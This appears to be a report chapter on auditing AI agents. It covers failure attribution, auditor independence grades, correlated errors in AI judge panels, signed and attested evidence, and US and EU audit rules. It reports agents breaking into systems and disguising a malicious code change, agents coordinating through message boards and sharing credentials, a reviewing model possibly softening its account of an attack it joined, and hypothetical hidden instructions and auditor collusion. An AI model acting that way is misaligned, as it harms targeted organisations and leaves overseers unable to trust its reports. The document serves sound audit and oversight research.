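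The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to check this description, it suggested that the description might have been too harsh.

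GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, so it may not have been an independent reviewer. The researchers noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had misled them. They still think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Their findings about the scale of the attack are fairly reliable because they could check the message counts against the transcripts. Their accounts of individual agents' motives are less reliable because they could not always read enough of a transcript to verify the AI's summary.

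### Which agent and which step

After a reviewer finds a failure, someone has to work out what caused it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and usually ask which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published an early benchmark for the task, Who&When, with records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now.

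A better reviewer would still struggle with the Hugging Face case, because no single agent or step explains it. One agent started the main message board, others found and shared credentials, and hundreds used what they had learned. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received tasks that traced back to one coordinator. Stopping the agent that started the main board might have changed little, because other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier.

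Part of the cause lay outside the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. In Anthropic's January incident, the agent had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the testing software kept the run going. The agent tried to quit seven more times. A reviewer who had to blame one agent and one step would probably pick the break-in to the other system and miss the software fault.

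Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again from that point. Anthropic did this with the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model accessed or attacked the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
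| Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added an instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In the reruns, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped the model. This suggests that the model acted as it did because nobody had told it what was off limits, a cause that no single step in the original transcript reveals. The reruns are imperfect because they start partway through a run and another model simulates the tools' responses.

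Reruns also require the original model. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the agents behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a sensible safety measure, but it left the investigators with only the transcripts. For outsiders to establish causes, a company would have to preserve the exact model version, its instructions and its tools, and give investigators a secure way to run it.

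## How independent the auditor and the evidence are

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them, supplied the transcripts, and made the model that did most of the reading. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the word "independent" hides such differences. They propose separate grades for who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to alter or invent the evidence.

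### Three grades, of which the lowest counts

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own report |
| 1 | A second team under the same managers | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
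| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud host | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, fixed-rule checks that anyone can rerun, and a separate route to the data | The same, plus hardware attestation |

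An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the company's own model and tools (0) to read the agent's own account of its work (0), the audit gets a 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots misses what the agent missed, and forged evidence can support any conclusion.

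If a company won't disclose which model and tools its agent uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

The lowest-grade rule is easy to apply but crude. Each scale ranks only its own levels, so a 1 for control may be better or worse than a 1 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary. The grades also do not measure whether the auditor asked a useful question.

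On these scales, GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts would get at most 1 for shared components, because the model was also one of those under review. It would also get 1 for evidence, because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own systems. Any finding that the researchers verified themselves deserves a better grade for shared components, because a person shares none with an AI agent.

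### How many independent opinions a panel contains

The pump manufacturer's auditor could have nine AI agents check every invoice and take a vote. How much this improves on a single unreliable agent depends on whether the nine make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are n reviewers, the errors of each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about another's. If it is 1, they always err together. The variance of the panel's average error is

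[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Reviewers | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2.3 |

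However many reviewers join, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

The value of 0.44 comes from a test of real models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of texts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the rounded figure of two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

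All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

A larger panel barely helped, as Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models gave only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on similar tasks. The number depends on what the panel is for, and the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people when they measured how closely the models' split of opinion matched people's. They could also improve small panels by replacing one or two accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes.

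These tasks are a rough guide to auditing because many of the texts are ambiguous, and an answer counts as "wrong" if most people disagreed with it. Whether an invoice matches an order is usually clearer, so the correlation between reviewers' errors could be quite different for that work. An auditor who relies on a panel can measure this correlation by recording which reviewers miss which planted errors.

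### Common-cause failure

The effective number measures how noisy a panel's average is, but an auditor often cares more about the chance that every reviewer misses the same fault.

In a common-cause failure, two supposedly separate checks fail together because they share a component or weakness. For example, a fraudster might hide text in an invoice that makes the payment agent's model treat the invoice as already approved. If the auditor's agents run on the same model, the text may well fool all of them, however many there are.

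In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a standard engineering model of such failures. With probability γ, something the reviewers share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each one misses it independently with probability q. The chance that the fault escapes all k reviewers is

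γ + (1 − γ)q^k

As k grows, the second term approaches zero, but γ remains as a floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander get a γ of about 4.6% by assuming that each reviewer alone misses 10% of faults and using the correlation from Kohli's judges.

That floor is an upper bound, however. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same miss rate and correlation fit another explanation, in which some faults are simply harder to spot than others:

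| Reviewers | Chance of escape if reviewers are independent | If they share a cause of failure | If some faults are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two explanations give the same results for one or two reviewers, so only a study with panels of three or more could distinguish them. The true floor could lie anywhere from zero to 4.6%. If some faults are merely harder to find, additional reviewers help, but it takes nine to match two independent ones.

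At a γ of 4.6%, shared causes account for 46% of a reviewer's misses. Under IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics, the expected share for deliberately different designs is only about 0.5% to 5%. The comparison suggests that buying models from several vendors gives a company less diversity than it might expect, although judging sentences is different from running safety equipment.

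For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend a program with fixed rules. Hidden text cannot change how such a program compares the account number on an invoice with the one in the supplier's contract. But the program checks only what it was written to check, and if it gets its data through the same faulty connection as the payment agent, it will make the same error.

### One agent under three audits

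Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent much like the manufacturer's payment agent. It compares orders, invoices and delivery records, flags mismatches and drafts findings. They consider four faults:

- **Hidden instruction:** text in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- **Duplicate invoice:** a second copy of an invoice arrives with different bank details.
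- **Edited log:** an operator changes the list of mismatches afterwards.
- **Secret cooperation:** the audited agent and an auditing agent suppress a finding together.

Under self-report, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own work. Self-report scores 0 on all three scales. Nobody else looks for what the agent missed, and nothing connects its statement to what happened.

In an internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent to repeat the matching from the provider's logs. This raises the control and evidence grades to 1, but the grade for shared components stays at 0 because the second agent uses the same model family and tools as the first. A hidden instruction that works on one agent is likely to work on the other, and an operator can still rewrite the logs.

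In the outside audit, the company pays a separate firm, which uses another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program. The agent's records are signed and witnessed, and hardware attestation covers the software that made them. The grades are 2 for control and 3 for the rest. The fixed-rule program catches the duplicate invoice, and any edit to the log makes a cryptographic check fail.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate the chance that each audit would find and report a fault the agent had missed:

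| Fault | Self-report | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Edited log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Secret cooperation | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

These figures follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a real audit. For the internal audit, they assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of catching what the first missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what it catches, which lowers the chance of a reported catch to 5.9%. For the hidden instruction in the outside audit, they assumed that only 5% of misses have a shared cause, which gives an 85.9% chance of a catch. They set the reporting rate there at 90%.

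Other reasonable values for the internal audit give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the fixed-rule program does not help against hidden instructions, the outside audit's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The zeros are also assumptions. The model gives self-report no credit and treats log edits and secret cooperation as undetectable in logs that the provider can change.

The model also leaves out anything that people check for themselves, so the 5.9% does not apply to an internal audit department that redoes a sample of invoices by hand. It leaves out false alarms too, although an auditor that flagged every invoice would be useless despite catching every fault.

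An internal team with different components and hardware attestation has a 51.6% chance of finding and reporting the hidden instruction, compared with 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on witnessed records. Under the model's other assumptions, the outside firm would do better only if the internal team reported less than about a tenth of what it found. A company that can afford only one improvement might therefore do better to change its auditor's tools than to hire an outsider, provided its internal team is free to report bad news.

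### What signatures, witnesses and hardware attestation prove

A signature ties a record to whoever holds the secret key, and a receipt from a transparency log proves that the record existed by a certain time. An outside log like this also prevents the company from showing different auditors different versions of its history.

A company can invent a record and then sign it. Hardware attestation addresses this problem. A processor calculates a hash of the code and settings it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor compares this hash with the one published for the agent's software. If the attestation also covers the key that signs the agent's records, the records can only have come from that software.

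| Who tampers | Agent's own report | Provider's log | Signed and witnessed | With hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its record | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An operator rewrites the log | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The provider rewrites old records | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The provider invents new records | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
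| Someone breaks the chip's protection | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

Hardware attestation proves which code ran, but it doesn't prove that the code worked correctly or that its inputs were true. A false approval can still pass all cryptographic verification, so an auditor has to redo the important checks.

Stronger protection also makes records more permanent, including any personal data in them, so Ghanem and Al-Bander advise using it only for the records that support the auditor's opinion. Researchers are developing purely mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, but these are not yet practical for the largest models.

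A record can pass all these tests and still cover only part of what happened. Certisyn, a company that checks and records the contents of public web pages, found this in its own data. Its software stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes. The company excluded 82 of its 3,413 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly that limit. The hash of such a reading is correct, and the company can sign it and have it witnessed, but it covers only the start of the page.

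Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the company excluded and why. Without this information, an auditor should draw no conclusion beyond what the record covers. Hardware attestation would not have helped Anthropic's first search for incidents, for example, because a set of runs was missing.

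### What happens when companies pay their auditors

Better tools do not help if the auditor has a reason to ignore the results. Strong evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must pay for an environmental audit every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. An independent agency also made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

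Where plants chose their own auditors, an audit reading was 29 percentage points more likely to show compliance than a repeat measurement of the same pollutant. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more accurately in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution.

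Low prices were part of the problem, because an honest auditor could hardly compete. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but the average plant paid about 24,000, and some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also tested the reforms mostly as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The repeat visits worked because a second person can measure the same chimney or drain. A second auditor can likewise repeat the payment agent's invoice matching, but has no comparable measurement for checking a claim that an agent will not deceive people.

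According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from AI developers fund most organisations that assess the most capable models. Even an assessor that takes no fee may soften its criticism, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

Demand for such auditors is about to grow. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that rules for auditors would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), who runs the firm that examined OneTrust, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Both have a commercial interest in rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that their concern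 is reasonable.

### The rules for certifying AI management

One set of rules for auditors already exists in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditation board reproduces both in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certification body:

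- may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk
- may point out room for improvement, but may not recommend specific solutions
- may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name
- must show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality

The general rules also recognise a two-year gap as a safeguard. For example, someone who has advised a company should wait two years before helping to certify it.

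These rules stop a certification body from checking its own work, but the company can still choose and pay the body, so the body would score at most 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. ISO/IEC 42006 sets no requirements for shared components or protected evidence, so a certification body could follow the standard's impartiality rules while using an AI auditor that runs on its client's own model.

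### Remedies and what they would cost

One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from a single client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often use a limit of 10% or 15%, but doubt that it would suit AI because there are so few large developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement would exceed both limits, because at least one company would provide at least a sixth of its income, or about 17%. To meet either limit, it would need other clients or other kinds of work.

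Strict conflict-of-interest rules, such as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, could exclude much of the available talent. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that assess these models, and many other experts hold shares in the developers. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical tasks while someone without shares in the company leads the audit.

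Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-risk sectors. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about which would work. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate estimate of risk, but mainly for losses it would have to cover. A levy would spread the cost across the industry, but someone would have to assign auditors to companies.

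A public body could also inspect auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for audits of listed companies, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who do it badly. Repeating a sample of audits, as in Gujarat, would raise the average cost of an audit. There are few published estimates of what these remedies would cost for AI.

The manufacturer's bank could apply some of these measures without waiting for a regulator. It could choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee, recover it through the loan interest, and write a right of access to the agents' records into the loan contract. The auditor could use its own fixed-rule program to check account numbers against contracts it obtained directly from suppliers. The software vendor could sign each record and send the bank a hash every night. For that check, the audit would score 3 for control, 3 for shared components and 2 for evidence. Adding hardware attestation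 would be worth the money only if the bank thought the vendor might invent records from the start.

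## Levels of assurance and the new audit requirements

Two equally independent auditors can do different amounts of work. One may query a model for three weeks, while the other spends two years inside the company that built it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much work an audit involved. Governments and companies have begun to require or promise audits of AI developers, mostly without specifying how thorough those audits must be.

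### The four levels

Each level tells readers how much the auditor examined and how much they took on trust:

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
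| 2 (moderate) | Months | Also some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
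| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and inspections at short notice | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor would probably succeed. A level 3 audit should detect most concealment. Level 4 is for cases where the reader of the audit does not trust the company at all, such as an arms-control-style agreement on AI between the United States and China.

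In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in current practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates.

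Apollo Research's recent work with GPT-6 Astra did not reach even level 1, because it lasted three days, well short of a few weeks. METR had access closer to level 2 when it investigated Anthropic's incidents, but it covered four incidents, not the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

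The name "limited assurance" could confuse accountants, who are not allowed to fall back on their own limited assurance when evidence is insufficient. A level 1 audit may still be defensible if its claim is narrow enough, such as what one system did in three weeks of tests. A conclusion about the whole company would be much harder to defend. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call level 1 work an audit.

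### Judging a company by one of its parts

An auditor can be right about the part they examined and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make this abstraction error, each of which fits a case from earlier or a simple example:

| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The auditor examines only the most visible system | Anthropic's filters ran on its ordinary customer service but not on its contractor platforms |
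| The settings change | The payment agent gains the right to edit bank details after the audit |
| Safe parts form an unsafe whole | The purchasing agent changes a supplier's bank details, and the payment agent pays the new account |
| The auditor checks the wrong boundary | A developer protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief can run the model without any filters |

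The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records can reveal undeclared activity. For example, if a developer has 100,000 chips and its declared work accounts for only 80,000, the auditor should ask what the rest are doing. This accounting is technically difficult, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept the company's figures without verifying them.

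If an audit covers the whole company, an auditor with a fixed budget can examine each part less closely. It therefore makes sense to look at the whole company first and then concentrate on its riskiest systems, even if the company would prefer to discuss its main product.

### Findings that expire

A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes a past period, so later changes do not make it false. But a customer usually wants to know about the current system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them changes. A finding about the payment agent might depend on the model version, the instructions and the software that blocks unknown accounts.

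Under the proposal, auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change at any moment, such as settings and the model's behaviour.

How long a finding survives depends heavily on which changes count. Suppose a system has n parts, and each changes at random about once every m days. The chance that nothing has changed after t days is

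e^(−nt/m)

If five parts each change about once every 90 days, something changes every 18 days on average. If any change invalidates a finding that depends on all five, the finding has a 19% chance of lasting 30 days. If only one change in ten invalidates it, the chance rises to 85%.

There is no agreement yet on what counts as an important change to an AI system. A company will be tempted to call its changes minor, but an auditor can't finish an audit if every reworded instruction needs a response. They could reduce disputes by agreeing in advance on a list of what each kind of change requires. For example, a new model version might always require fresh tests, while a corrected spelling mistake would require only a log entry.

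Expiry dates don't solve the problem of unreported changes. If a supplier replaces the model behind its sales agent, the pump manufacturer may never find out, and a finding about how the manufacturer's own agents deal with that supplier would remain in force.

### Harm that falls between audits

Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme to companies that develop the most capable models and leave out those that only use them. The manufacturer and its suppliers would therefore need other kinds of audit. Suppose every company involved in the overpriced bearings had one:

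| Company | What its auditor might correctly conclude |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model | It follows its safety policies |
| Vendor that hosts the manufacturer's agents | Its access controls worked all year |
| Manufacturer | It asked three suppliers for quotes and chose the cheapest |
| Each supplier | Its sales agent stayed within its price limits |

All these audits could turn up no problems even if the sales agents had pushed one another's prices up. Raising the assurance level from 1 to 4 would not help, because a higher level means a deeper look inside one company. Treating one company as the whole system is, in effect, another abstraction error.

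The scheme's list of risks includes "emergent social phenomena", but the term refers to harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence, rather than emergent behaviour among agents. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits of developers must be combined with assessments of how companies use the models, but they do not say who should examine dealings between companies.

A partial exception is when all three sales agents run on one developer's model. That developer may hold transcripts from every side, and its auditor could look for signs of coordination. But the developer's contracts with the suppliers may forbid this, and the auditor would need a reason to look.

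New audit products for companies that use agents have the same boundary. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. The vendor that hosts the manufacturer's agents could buy it and learn more than it would from SOC 2 alone, but the audit would still exclude the suppliers' agents unless the suppliers agreed to take part.

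### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on AI safety. It covers the companies' most capable models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers:

- controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems
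- an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports

The outside auditor must assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Auditors call this operating effectiveness. The accord does not clearly require an assessment of whether the controls are well designed, so a company could install a monitor that looks only for known attacks, and an auditor could truthfully report that it ran all year. The first layer does include a goal for the models' behaviour, but no auditor could confirm that a model will never hack into anything.

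In December, the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

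The auditors will therefore begin up to a month before the standards have to exist. They can use that time for planning and reviewing existing controls, but they cannot yet test whether the company met its new standards throughout a period. They have no deadline for finishing.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the outside auditor are both meant "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is normally the company's job. An auditor who did it would become part of the controls being audited, and someone else would have to audit them. The phrase may be loose wording, but the contracts should state whether the auditor is responsible for monitoring.

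The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also said he would name someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

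Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a start, and its text leaves open turning the commitments into law. A bill in Congress would create a similar legal obligation by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

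Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One could hire a firm to check a few controls that the firm had helped design, while the other could give an outside team months of access to everything.

### State laws

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to none. A developer that makes the most capable models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and from 1 January 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

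The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Since the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit also checks whether they did. Wilson Sonsini describes the scope slightly more narrowly, as compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks. On either reading, the auditor judges the company's conduct, not whether a model is safe. Akerman compares this to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

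The behaviour of the models still matters indirectly. A framework must say which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do about them, so an auditor can check whether the developer ran the promised tests and acted on the results. But the developer sets the thresholds, and if its framework contains no test of how agents behave in groups, the auditor has nothing to check there. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* does at least require frameworks to cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. This is useful because several of the incidents of 2026 began in internal tests.

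The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm the manufacturer might suffer. It covers only single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Supplier B's quote was about €7,500 above the normal price. It would take more than 100,000 such purchases to reach $1 billion, and they would not be a single incident.

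The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Their report must explain each departure from the Act and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, and to send the report to the state. The recommendations help the developer, but an auditor who returns the next year may be assessing their own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from recommending specific solutions for that reason.

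The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the developer's revenue and no more than the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the fines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the independent checks in Illinois. Neither state requires an annual outside audit, although both considered rules that would have made one easier:

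- **California:** an analysis by the California Assembly describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that required annual outside audits of compliance with developers' own safety protocols.
- **New York:** an earlier text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required protocols specific enough for a third party to check readily.

The New York wording addressed a weakness in audits that check a company against its own rules. If a company promises in its framework only to "take appropriate measures", an auditor can hardly find that it broke that promise. Strict auditing may even encourage companies to make vague promises, unless the law requires precise ones or the public demands them.

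### European checks and enforcement

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The assessment checks the system and the provider's quality management against the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, human oversight and logging. But for most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider may do the assessment itself. Such a self-assessment is not assurance in the sense used here, because nobody outside the responsible party reaches the conclusion. Outside bodies take part mainly in assessments of some biometric systems and of products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

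Under the Act, an assessment in effect expires when the provider substantially changes a high-risk system, and the provider must then repeat it. Changes that the provider planned and documented for a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial. The EU has postponed these rules to the same dates as the logging duties.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following its code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. These tests measure what a model can do and tends to do, so they assess the system's behaviour more directly than an Illinois audit does.

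Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed the break-ins described earlier, as soon as that month. An investigation would show how far the Commission can look into a developer's internal testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. That argument is weaker for a model already on sale when the incident happened.

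The American and European instruments ask outsiders to check different things:

| Instrument | Is an outside check required? | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised voluntarily | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework, and the controls behind it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable |
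| EU conformity assessment | Only for some systems | The system and quality management, against the Act's requirements |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The model's abilities and tendencies |
| European Commission | When it chooses to evaluate | The developer's compliance and the risks of the model |

None of them explicitly requires a joint test of several companies' agents.

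### Whether the audits will be any good

Brundage and colleagues admit that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing these developers. This is a practical problem in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". General standards explain how to gather evidence, but not which tests a safe model should pass. A first standard for evaluators, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. It also covers only how evaluators work and doesn't specify what a developer must achieve.

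One reply is that standards grow out of practice. An auditor can already check precise promises, and each published report would show which promises were too vague to test. That is a good reason to start auditing, but early reports deserve less trust, and clean reports from two different auditors may not mean the same thing.

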